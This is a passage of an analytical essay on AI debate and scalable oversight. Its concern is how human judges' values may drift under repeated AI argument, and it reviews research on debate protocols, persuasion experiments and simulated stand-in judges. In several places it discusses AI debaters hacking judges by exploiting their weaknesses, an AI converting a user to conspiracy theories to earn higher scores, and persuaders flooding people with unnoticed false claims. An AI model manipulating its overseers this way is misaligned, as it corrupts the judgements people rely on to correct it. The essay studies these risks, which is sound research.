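In the random version, one condition limits how much a change in the judge can affect the final answer. The probability of the final answer can shift by at most K times the largest shift in the probability of any single human answer, where K depends on the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need this condition to stop small errors from adding up, but it can also be used to compare H₀ with H₁. If K is 2 and no human answer has shifted by more than 3 percentage points, the final answer has shifted by at most 6. But K can be very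 large for long arguments, and drift can be large on some questions. Suppose the original judge would agree that closeness is favouritism 5% of the time and the later judge 90%. Even if K is only 2, the limit is then 170 percentage points, which has no effect because a probability can't shift by more than 100.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses another weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so that everybody knows one part is false but nobody can find it. Suppose a huge number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but the dishonest debater insists that it is, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factors. To find a false claim, the opponent would have to factor the number,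 which may be practically impossible.

In the new protocol, the opponent gives each part of the argument a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw. The first debater must then say which probability is wrong and in which direction. Human judgement enters only in the final round, again as a fixed oracle. An honest debater can be sure of winning only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts change the conclusion only slightly. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after the authors found an error in the main theorem.

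Stability is a sensible requirement for vague human judgements, and it would probably limit the effect of a judge who occasionally changed an answer at random. It does not protect against a judge who has firmly changed her view of a question on which the conclusion depends. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols that need only one AI, but these also assume an oracle that answers the questions put to it.

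The proofs are therefore compatible with drift. They would apply to the woman both before and after the weeks of pressure, but the correct answer would be different.

### Strong judges and weak judges

Irving and Askell expect debate to act as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone reveals her bias could reach unbiased verdicts, because honest debaters will reveal it. But a judge who enjoys hearing her bias confirmed will reward debaters who confirm it, and her verdicts may become more biased than they would be without debate. If this is right, debate improves the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens the verdicts of those below it.

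Majority voting works like this under simple assumptions. If eleven people each independently have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but if their chance is 40%, this drops to about 25%. Irving and Askell call the threshold for debate only an intuition. The region in between could be very large, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests a difference of this kind between people and weaker models.

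The threshold makes sense for factual questions, where a strong judge can tell which debater is right. It is less clear what makes someone a strong judge of her own values. Irving and Askell suggest testing debate on job applications, because employers respond differently to identical résumés depending on whether the name sounds white or African American. Most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter, so an argument that stops a judge from relying on it has removed a fault. There is no such agreement about whether closeness should matter. If debate makes the woman indifferent to it, people will disagree about whether debate has improved or damaged her judgement, depending on whether they regard closeness as a bias or share her loyalty to the hospice.

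The same difficulty affects judge hacking. This can be understood as a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In judge hacking, a debater gets the verdict by exploiting a weakness in the judge rather than by having the better answer. It is easiest to recognise when the question has a correct answer. In one protocol from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on training with feedback from AI judges, the judge decides whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct and is instructed to ignore persuasive language.

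Judges also make mistakes that nobody has induced. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an AI judge that rejected a correct computer program, although both debaters had correctly described how it worked. The judge claimed that one line would overwrite the wrong item in a list, but the line directly above it prevented this. An occasional mistake like this does little harm to training, but if the judge makes it regularly, debaters can learn to rely on it.

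For value questions, whether a debater's win counts as a hack can depend on when we ask. The first time the favouritism argument works on the woman late in the evening, the debater has exploited her tiredness. After several weeks she accepts the argument at any time of day, so by her current standards a debater who uses it is giving a good reason.

### Safety cases and systematic error

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere have sketched one for debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI that does research inside an AI company. They argue that it would be safe if four claims held:

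- Training has taught it to play the debate game well.
- Playing well means giving correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
- Continued training keeps that share small while the AI is in use.
- A few errors can't cause a disaster in this setting.

They don't think current techniques could support a strong argument of this kind. They also exclude questions that involve value judgements, partly because they expect people to be less systematically biased about the remaining ones. This restriction is reasonable for a first attempt, but it means even a complete version of their argument would not cover the bequest. Somebody would also have to recognise the value judgements to exclude them, and some in research are easy to miss, such as which results are worth pursuing.

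Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest things to secure, even when no value questions are involved. Random errors should average out during training, but systematic ones would not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors. In mathematics, developers could compare verdicts with known answers. In other fields, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking whether the judgements look roughly reasonable and whether they show known biases. The woman's later verdicts would probably pass this check, because leaving £80,000 to an effective charity looks reasonable.

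They also describe a trick that could misrepresent a judge's values without changing them. A debater might use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and judges who see only the last small question wouldn't notice. One part might establish that the woman wants to honour closeness, meaning her debt to the nurses, and another that £5,000 is a generous gift to a charity close to the donor, meaning nearby. She could accept both claims without agreeing that £5,000 honours her debt.

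The AISI post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses whether debate rules could tolerate a judge who is sometimes systematically wrong. It assumes that she answers at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. The debater who challenges a claim may overrule her on any questions it chooses, up to that fraction. With debaters of unlimited ability, a claim wins only if some argument for it survives every such set of changed answers.

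The rule could in principle protect the original judge, if we count every answer she would reject as an error. But the fraction of errors is hard to measure. Suppose drift has changed the woman's answers only on questions that set closeness against the number of lives saved, and these make up 1% of the questions people normally ask her. Debaters who have learned where she is persuadable might steer 60% of their debates to such questions. Allowing errors on 1% of the questions in those debates would then cover very little of the drift. The post raises this problem for errors in general. Developers can see which questions trained debaters bring to the judge, but they may not know which questions she would normally face.

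A commenter asked how anyone could check the fraction without correct answers to compare it with. The reply was that developers could sometimes get more accurate answers by using more people with more expertise and giving them more time. Otherwise, they could raise the allowance until debate stopped being useful, then lower it a little. More experts would help with questions about the hospice's accounts, but their answers would not be a more accurate version of the woman's own.

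Debate also has trouble when several arguments depend on the same idea. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success and people judge it in systematically flawed ways. In a post with the same title, they warn that debate may not work on such tasks because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that aren't independent. The charity's debater might say that closeness is favouritism, that it is an accident of birth and that it would look arbitrary to a stranger. If the woman counts these as three reasons when they all rest on the idea that she should be impartial, they will move her further than they should.

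### Later verdicts and later debaters

A single debate may hardly affect the judge, but training needs many. In each round, developers train the debaters on her verdicts, and she then judges the debates that the new debaters produce. If Dₙ stands for the debaters after *n* rounds and Hₙ for the judge at that point, then

Dₙ₊₁ = Train(Dₙ, Hₙ)

Hₙ₊₁ = Hₙ after judging debates between copies of Dₙ₊₁

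Irving and colleagues considered whether debaters might use information from earlier debates, and concluded that this wouldn't change the best way to play. They treated each debate as a separate game, but debates aren't separate if one changes the judge's values before the next.

Debate does have an advantage here over training a single AI. In the example by Carroll and colleagues, an AI gains by converting Bob to conspiracy theories because he then gives it higher scores at every later step. In a debate, one side's gain is the other's loss, so making the judge easier to please doesn't raise the debaters' total reward. If the debaters are also copies of one model that can take either side, neither has a lasting interest in moving the judge towards the charity, so an AI would gain little by planning to convert her.

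Unplanned changes are harder to prevent. Suppose that the favouritism argument at first wins half its debates, and that arguments become slightly more convincing as they become familiar. By chance, the favouritism argument wins a little more often in one round. The debaters then use it more, so the woman hears it more, and it wins more often still. If chance had favoured the argument about the cold daughter, she might have become more attached to the hospice instead. Two training runs that began with the same woman could therefore end with judges who have opposite preferences. If people instead tire of familiar arguments, the process would correct itself. Only experiments on people can show which effect is stronger.

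Developers might also change the judge deliberately. Irving and Askell hope that practice and training can make people better judges, as they have made people better forecasters. Developers can measure this improvement against known answers on factual questions, but on value questions a judge who has improved may give the same verdicts as one whose values have drifted.

With several judges, the standard can change even if nobody's values do. Irving and colleagues suggest giving more weight to better judges, and one way to find them is to compare each judge with the majority. If most judges care little about closeness, the woman will look like a poor judge. Her verdicts will count for less in the next round, and the debaters will learn that arguments about the nurses rarely win.

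Debate training may not end when people start using the AI. Under Buhl and colleagues' plan, developers regularly retrain it on the same reward function to stop its error rate from drifting. This works only if the judgements behind the reward also stay the same. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases for paying too little attention to risks over a system's whole life, which established safety-critical industries treat as central. Tests of the judges before the first round would be weak evidence about their judgements after they had read thousands of debates.

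Irving and colleagues propose a simple way to check whether debate is working, by asking the judge for her opinion after different statements. If each new statement still changes her mind at the end, the debate hasn't settled anything. A judge whose values are drifting might pass this check more easily every round. Once the woman has stopped caring about closeness, the hospice's debater can say little to change her mind, so debates about the bequest become shorter and she becomes more confident in her verdicts.

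## Experiments on human judges who change their minds

If debate works, judges should correct mistaken answers more often than they abandon correct ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, tested this on people and AI models. The study covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and the 3D printing of human organs, with ten narrower questions about each. Every question had a known answer, although no specialists checked the statements.

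In one example, a participant first said whether she thought humans had built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. She then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the other was that it paid for some early research and lost interest. She rated her confidence from 0 to 100, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

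Of the 92 people who did this, 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards, a rise from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen people corrected a wrong answer and four gave up a right one. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among those who began with a false belief about the general topic, and from 62% to 70% among the rest, though neither gain was statistically significant by itself.

### One adviser instead of two

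The comparison condition was consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The experimenters assign the answer, so the AI sometimes argues for a wrong one. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on human feedback, where a person assesses an AI's answer without hearing from an opponent.

Among the 80 people in this condition, 16 corrected a wrong answer and 18 gave up a right one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, more than in the debate group, where it rose from 58 to 68.

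This is weaker evidence for debate over consultancy than it may appear. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, which left it more room to improve, and it finished only nine points above the consultancy group. Chance could easily produce a nine-point gap between groups of this size. The nineteen-to-four split in changes within the debate group is more convincing.

Earlier experiments had given mixed results. In 2022, short debates about reading passages did not help people. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and in 2024 Khan and colleagues reported that non-experts reached up to 88% accuracy in a similar set-up. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave AI judges no consistent advantage over answering directly when there was no hidden text. The October 2026 experiment had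 no hidden text either, but its human judges knew much less about the topics than the debaters did.

The experimenters also tested whether a debate changes a person's wider view. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s ban might be asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the earlier question. The experimenters take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the result was not significantly above chance.

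Combining judges' votes helped. The experimenters sorted people who had seen the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

### How the model judges differed

AI judges usually knew more at the start and gained less. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after it read debates, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, which is about chance.

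The experimenters also instructed models to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4 with false beliefs got 13% of the questions right before the debates and 8% after them, whereas people with false beliefs improved a great deal. But instructed beliefs are a poor substitute for real ones. The experimenters told the model both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that didn't change its answers may just have been following the first instruction. Other models responded differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, improved from 50% to 60% across both kinds of belief.

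The human results fit the idea that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability. The model results don't fit it neatly, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started at almost the same accuracy, but one became more accurate and the other less.

### Judges with strong opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested human judges on COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong feelings. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, and the correct answers were taken from scientific papers. The 68 judges were Americans, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Each judged several claims, which gave 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant.

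Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views ended at 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy. Sceptical judges ended at 69.0% after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups did about equally well with debate, despite their different starting beliefs.

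In 223 of the consultancies, the consultant argued against the judge's first answer. It changed the judge's mind in 75% of the sessions where it was right and 51% of those where it was wrong. But most of the judges' first answers were right, so a consultant who disagreed with them was usually wrong. Rahman and colleagues' percentages imply that judges changed their minds in about 133 of these sessions, 62 times to the right answer and 71 times to the wrong one. A developer who took each change as a sign that the judge had learned something would have been wrong more than half the time.

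Adding an opponent reduced this problem considerably. Judges with mainstream views gave up a right answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. These results are encouraging for factual questions, such as how much money the hospice needs. They are less informative about the woman's general outlook, because a sceptic might change her answer about cloth masks and remain just as suspicious of health authorities.

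### Questions without an answer key

Experiments on debate rarely use questions of value. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) did use subjective questions, but it measured how persuasive AIs are when they argue for or against their own prior beliefs. The October 2026 experimenters say they avoided such questions because a shift in someone's view on a subjective matter doesn't show that her judgement has improved, and so doesn't show that her verdicts have become a better training signal. They plan a separate paper on the subject.

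Some small studies show that people change their minds on contested issues. In *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (2026), six people watched AI-generated debates on twenty topics, performed as Japanese rap battles. They changed their stated position in 63 of 120 cases, usually by one step or towards neutral. With so few people and apparently no comparison group, it is hard to tell how much the debates caused these changes.

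*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a study in which 83 participants discussed a controversial topic with a chatbot. When the chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% when it gave a balanced view and 33% when it always agreed. One-sided opposition changed more people's opinions than balance did, which fits the hope that opposing arguments partly cancel out. But a third changed their opinion even when the chatbot agreed with them, so some of the changes probably had little to do with the other side's arguments.

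*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a much larger experiment, tried to tell good influence from bad without an answer key, using deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and state their views again. The idea is that people with different politics can accept this process as fair without agreeing on where it should lead. This is close to asking a judge to accept a procedure in advance.

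The experiment had 4,088 American participants, most of whom discussed policy proposals with one of six AI models. The rest talked to a model about travel. The 65 proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, and the models were not told to persuade anyone. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain support in the AI conversations. The travel conversations showed no such pattern, so the effect seems to come from discussing the policies and not merely from talking to an AI.

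However, the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the AI conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that similar shifts need not come from similar thinking. An AI could move people in the same direction as a fair discussion by telling them what to think. The comparison also concerns averages, so even if the average citizen came to care less about closeness after deliberating, it would not follow that this was the considered judgement of the woman with the bequest.

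### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

AI models can be far more persuasive when told to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. None of the policy questions had a known right answer.

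The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the control conversations, and the AI raised it 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching helped the debaters only a little, even though they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Among people who had initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

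The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims dropped from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well (R² = 0.89), and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well (R² = 0.75). Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought it had lied or made things up.

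A judge's agreement is therefore rather weak evidence for a developer that the AI gave her good reasons, since she may have agreed only because it gave her many. Her sense of having learned something is also weak evidence, because false claims were as strongly associated with that feeling as true ones.

These conversations had no opponent, so debate might do better. But an opponent would need time and space to answer 37 claims, and a judge who can't spot the false ones may not be able to tell which replies succeed. Limiting the length of statements could therefore help debate, apart from saving the judge's time. In the October 2026 experiment, each debater had at most 100 words per turn, so its good results may not hold without a word limit.

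The fourth experiment is close to the bequest example. Participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. In the bequest example, the charity's debater can use this kind of argument, but the hospice's debater mostly can't. Nobody in the experiment argued for a rival cause or for keeping the money, so it doesn't show how much people would have donated if they had heard the other side.

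### Most of the change had gone by September

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the same positions five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversations to 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The follow-up was not preregistered, but the AI's advantage over humans remained when the researchers corrected for people who didn't reply.

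About 85% of the effect disappeared without any attempt to undo it, which eases the worry that a single conversation could permanently change a judge's values.

But it is less reassuring for training, because developers normally collect a verdict straight after the argument, when the effect is strongest. Suppose the woman with the bequest hears a persuasive case one evening, lowers the hospice's share to £20,000, and drifts back to £65,000 by the spring. The AI has already learned from the £20,000, so it would represent a version of her who existed for perhaps a week.

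Training also exposes judges to many conversations, and we can't learn from this experiment how their effects combine. If each one permanently moved a judge by 1.9 points and the effects added up, ten would move the judge by 19 points. But later conversations might do little more than refresh the effect of the first, or judges might tire of the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

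How long a change of mind lasts doesn't settle whether it was legitimate. Someone may forget a good argument and return to her old view out of habit, although she would accept the argument again if she heard it. A change produced by constant pressure may last for years. But if a change fades, that counts against treating the first verdict as a considered judgement, since a person who has thought something through should be able to remember at least why she changed her mind.

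### Changing one's mind without any persuader

People also change their answers when nobody is trying to influence them. In the kidney experiment by Keswani and colleagues, which had no correct answers and no AI giving advice, participants changed their answers in 6–20% of repeated comparisons. This gives some idea of how much change to expect from ordinary second thoughts and inattention.

To identify what kind of change this was, the researchers split the participants at the median on two measures. The first was how consistently a person answered the repeated comparisons. The second was how similar the models fitted to that person's choices were from session to session. These models estimate how much weight the person gave to facts such as the number of dependent children or years on the waiting list.

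Of the participants, 147 were stable on both measures. They relied on few facts at first and came to rely even more on the one they thought most important. Another 49 answered consistently although their models changed, and they too simplified their approach over time. A third group of 55 often reversed their answers while their weights stayed much the same, which looks like noise around a settled view. The remaining 153 were unstable on both measures, changed their weights considerably between sessions, and spent less time on each choice than the third group.

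The data don't firmly establish that the simplifying groups were working out what they believe, or that the last group was answering carelessly. Tired people also simplify, and someone whose weights keep changing may be treating each pair of patients as a separate case. Across all participants, those who took longer to decide were slightly less consistent, so carelessness can't fully explain the inconsistency. We also can't infer from the group sizes how common reasoned change is, because splitting people at the median guarantees that about half will count as unstable on each measure.

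Keswani and colleagues therefore want researchers to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Participants who finished all five sessions described how they had decided, but only once, at the end, so their descriptions can't show what changed between sessions.

### Whether people accept the change

The experiments with known answers support only the claim that a judge who changes her mind about a fact is more likely to change it for the better when the debater has an opponent. Changes of mind about facts, like the woman's when she saw the hospice's accounts, are the least worrying kind for drift.

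The experiments on policies and donations are closer to questions of value, but they mostly measure how much people change. Hewitt and colleagues came nearest to asking people about the change itself. Within minutes of the conversation, about 44% of those who had discussed policy with an AI said it had changed their views. This shows that they noticed a change, but it doesn't show whether they approved of it. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues came much later, but it measured people's current attitudes and did not ask whether they were glad to have been persuaded.

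Even asking people months later whether they approve of their new views would not be enough, since the woman would approve of hers after the weeks of pressure. It would help more to know whether people would have agreed to the method beforehand if someone had described it to them fairly. The participants in the persuasion experiments agreed to join a study and have a conversation, but nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI.

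## Models that stand in for the judge

Training a large AI can take far more verdicts than any judge has time to give, so developers often collect a limited number from people and have a model predict the rest. The AI then learns to get favorable verdicts from this stand-in model, and it satisfies the judge only as far as the model predicts her verdicts correctly.

Saving money is a strong reason to use models in place of human judges. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Jan Leike (2023) estimated that running a reasonably representative panel of citizens would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also estimated that a language model of the time was about 200 times cheaper than the fastest typist on the American minimum wage, so one dollar would pay for a simulated discussion that would take people tens of hours.

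### One verdict in a thousand

Suppose the woman with the bequest reads 400 pairs of answers to questions about gifts, promises and family duties, and picks the better answer in each pair. Developers can fit a model to these choices. The model gives every answer a score *r*, and the usual assumption is that

P(she prefers A to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

where σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the choices she made come out as likely. Alternatively, the developers can take an existing language model and put a description of her, or some of her past answers, in its prompt.

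They then use the stand-in to judge about 400,000 pairs she has never seen, and train the AI on those verdicts. She has supplied about one verdict in a thousand. In debate, the stand-in picks the winner based on the arguments. In amplification, distillation replaces her in a similar way.

Her 400 choices don't settle most of the new questions. Perhaps none of the 400 involved a cousin abroad, or a charity whose patients she might one day meet. The stand-in model still gives a verdict, and it has to fill in whatever she left open with what it learned elsewhere.

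### What fills the gaps

Jang, Min and colleagues (*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, 2026) measured this by gradually removing information about the people a model was meant to imitate. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to choose between two positions on each of eight Korean policy questions. With no description of a person, the model gave the same answer every time or almost every time on six questions, although real Koreans were divided on all eight. On average, the share of its answers favoring the first position differed from the share of real Koreans favoring it by 41 percentage points.

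Describing simulated people by sex, age, education and region reduced the gap to 30 points. Adding a full life story did not reduce it further (31 points). The simulated people were also much too alike. Two who shared all four characteristics gave the same first and second choices 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people. The model often reversed the differences between groups. Real people over 60 were slightly more likely than people in their twenties to want stronger penalties for polluters, but among simulated people, those over 60 were the age group least likely to want them.

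An accurate description can still produce a stand-in for the wrong person. If developers tell a model that the woman is elderly, lives in a small town and lost her mother in a hospice, it may imitate a typical elderly woman instead of her, and two quite different women who fit that description could get the same stand-in.

A stand-in may also have a firm view where the judge has none. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions that divide people, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. The models were often neutral when they answered directly, but they usually took a side when they acted as judges, even though the instructions allowed a tie. If the woman can't decide between two answers, a stand-in that picks one adds to the training data a preference she doesn't have.

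### How well can a model know one person?

The Korean results concern groups, and a description of a few lines gives a model little information about a person. In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for around two hours each and used the transcripts to simulate each person. Radharapu and colleagues cite the result as up to 85% accuracy, but that figure is the rate at which the models matched people's survey answers divided by the rate at which the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of her answers, a model with a ratio of 85% matches 68% of them.

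The comparison is fair, since a model shouldn't be expected to predict slips of attention. But the ratio can exceed 100%. Suppose the woman has a settled view on every yes-or-no question, and each answer has an 8% chance of being a slip. Her answers on two occasions would then agree about 85% of the time. A model that always gave her settled view would match 92% of her answers, which is more than her own earlier answers would match.

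Drift depends more on which questions the stand-in gets wrong than on how many. Suppose one question in twenty depends on closeness. A stand-in that gets only 10% of those questions right, but 95% of the rest, would still be right about 91% of the time. Its accuracy would look excellent, but the AI would learn to ignore the hospice.

Researchers now often call a model of a particular person a digital twin. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tests twins on a personality questionnaire and on tasks that reveal biases in reasoning. For the reasoning tasks, it reports accuracy separately from correlation, which is useful because a twin can do well on only one of them. If a twin always put the hospice's share £10,000 too low, its answers would correlate perfectly with the woman's but never be correct. A twin that always gives the most popular answer could often be correct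 without capturing how she differs from other people. The paper also tests whether twins' answers to different parts of the questionnaire are related in the same way as people's answers. A stand-in needs this to answer new questions, where it has to combine her concerns as she would.

### Predicting a change of mind

An AI that followed a perfect model of the woman's present answers would still leave the hospice £70,000. To follow her considered judgement, it needs a model of what she would say after thinking. Developers can check such a model only against the answers of people who have done that thinking. Deliberative polls, which Hewitt and colleagues used to judge the influence of AI, provide some of these answers.

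In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) described each of 526 American voters from a 2019 poll to language models, using thirteen facts such as party, age and income. They asked the models the poll's questions before and after giving them balanced briefing material. Five questions were about supporters of the opposing party, including whether those supporters think clearly. The real voters became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B also became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much. DeepSeek V3 barely changed, and GPT-5.1 became more hostile by 0.50 points.

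Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. The voters simulated by GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less hostile by 0.75 points, more than three times the change in the real voters. Reflection on the arguments can hardly explain a shift of that size after an article about pasta.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the real voters also met in small groups and heard from competing experts, while the models mainly read the briefing. But the results for individuals are discouraging too. For 415 voters, both the voter and the GPT-5.1 version of them moved on at least one of the same five questions. On average, the model moved in the opposite direction to the voter 53% of the time, which is about what chance would produce. Chance variation in the voters' own answers would hide some predictive ability, and the model had only thirteen facts about each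 voter, far less than a two-hour interview would provide. Still, this result gives no reason to think that the model could predict which way a particular person would move.

Jang and colleagues found similar problems in newer models. In 2017, a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who chose a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue, and 59.2% after a three-day meeting. The researchers used real survey records to build 498 simulated panellists, who discussed the question in groups of six. The simulated panellists' initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, and after discussion a majority favoured stopping construction under all six models. The models could state the real outcome when asked directly, and hiding the plant's name did not bring their results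 meaningfully closer to the panel's.

The human panel spent three days with experts and moderators, much more than the simulated groups had. The panel's total could also have stayed stable while many people changed sides in opposite directions, and the organisers did not release the individual records from the later surveys. So this experiment can't show whether any simulated panellist's views changed in the same way as those of the person it represented.

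It does show that a simulated change of mind does not have to come from discussion. When panellists could see only their own earlier statements, they ended up within nine points of where the discussions had taken them. In the experiments on other policy questions, about half the simulated people changed sides during a discussion, but far fewer did so when the prompt repeated their starting position in one line. A developer could therefore get a stand-in that keeps the woman's £70,000 or one that abandons it, depending on whether the prompt mentions the figure.

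The simulated panellists were also easily persuaded by arguments attributed to themselves. Jang and colleagues gave them an argument against their current position and varied who had supposedly made it. When the argument was labelled as coming from their own previous turn, 81–93% switched sides. This resembles the problem with HCH in which the woman believes a claim because it comes from a copy of herself. A tree built from stand-ins like these could end up accepting almost any claim.

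### Recording people as they deliberate

Neither experiment trained its models on records of people deliberating. Leike had proposed doing so in 2023, for questions about what a society wants its AI systems to do. Developers would hire people from varied backgrounds to discuss questions such as how a chatbot should reply when someone asks about abortion, with AI assistants supplying the facts. Each participant would write a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views, and a model would learn to imitate each participant given that text. Copies of the model, each given a different background, would then discuss new questions, and a vote or a search for compromise would combine their conclusions.

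In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues (2025) consider a related use, in which a learned model takes part in a group decision on someone's behalf. Leike intended simulations for the huge number of small questions for which nobody would convene a panel, and did not want them to take over important decisions. He imagined a button that would let a ChatGPT user object to an answer and start a simulated discussion of it.

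He acknowledged that language models carry stereotypes, that the method of combining votes could determine much of the outcome, and that nobody could be held responsible for a bad decision. He also thought it technically hard to simulate people changing their minds. Developers could check the simulated panels against real ones, which he considered the most meaningful but also the most expensive test.

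Designers may be tempted to make the simulated participants more willing to compromise than the real ones. Leike saw an advantage in this but admitted it would make the simulation less faithful. For example, the woman might refuse to trade away the hospice's ward, then read a transcript in which her simulated self traded it for a footbridge.

Leike's long-term worry was how to make simulated people smarter without changing what they value, which he presented as an important open problem. Some questions need more expertise than the participants have, and smarter simulated people would presumably answer them better. But people's values tend to change as they become more educated and learn to think more critically. Such a change in a simulated stand-in would be identity drift, and it could happen even if the living judge did not change.

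Leike described his plan as a step towards Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, but his model was meant to represent what people value now, without extrapolating. If people later changed their minds, developers would record new discussions and train the model again. He accepted that the model's moral progress would be no faster than people's own. This seems the honest choice, because nobody has to take responsibility for the opinions of a future self who may never exist, but it also gives up part of the aim of amplification and debate.

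### Leanings from the training data

When a model stands in for a judge, its verdicts on questions the judge never addressed depend partly on how developers trained the underlying model. *Value Drifts* followed several small language models through the later stages of training, using 550 questions on eleven topics such as immigration. In the first stage, a model imitates example answers. When Llama-3-3B imitated records of real conversations with a chatbot, the average probability that it would answer neutrally about immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. When the same model imitated artificial task instructions instead, neutral answers hardly increased, but answers in favour of immigration became more common. People mainly use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions about immigration.

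In the next stage, a model learns to favour chosen answers over rejected ones. With widely used data, this rarely changed the values the model already expressed, because the chosen and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. Artificial data in which the answers' values differed more could change the model's values.

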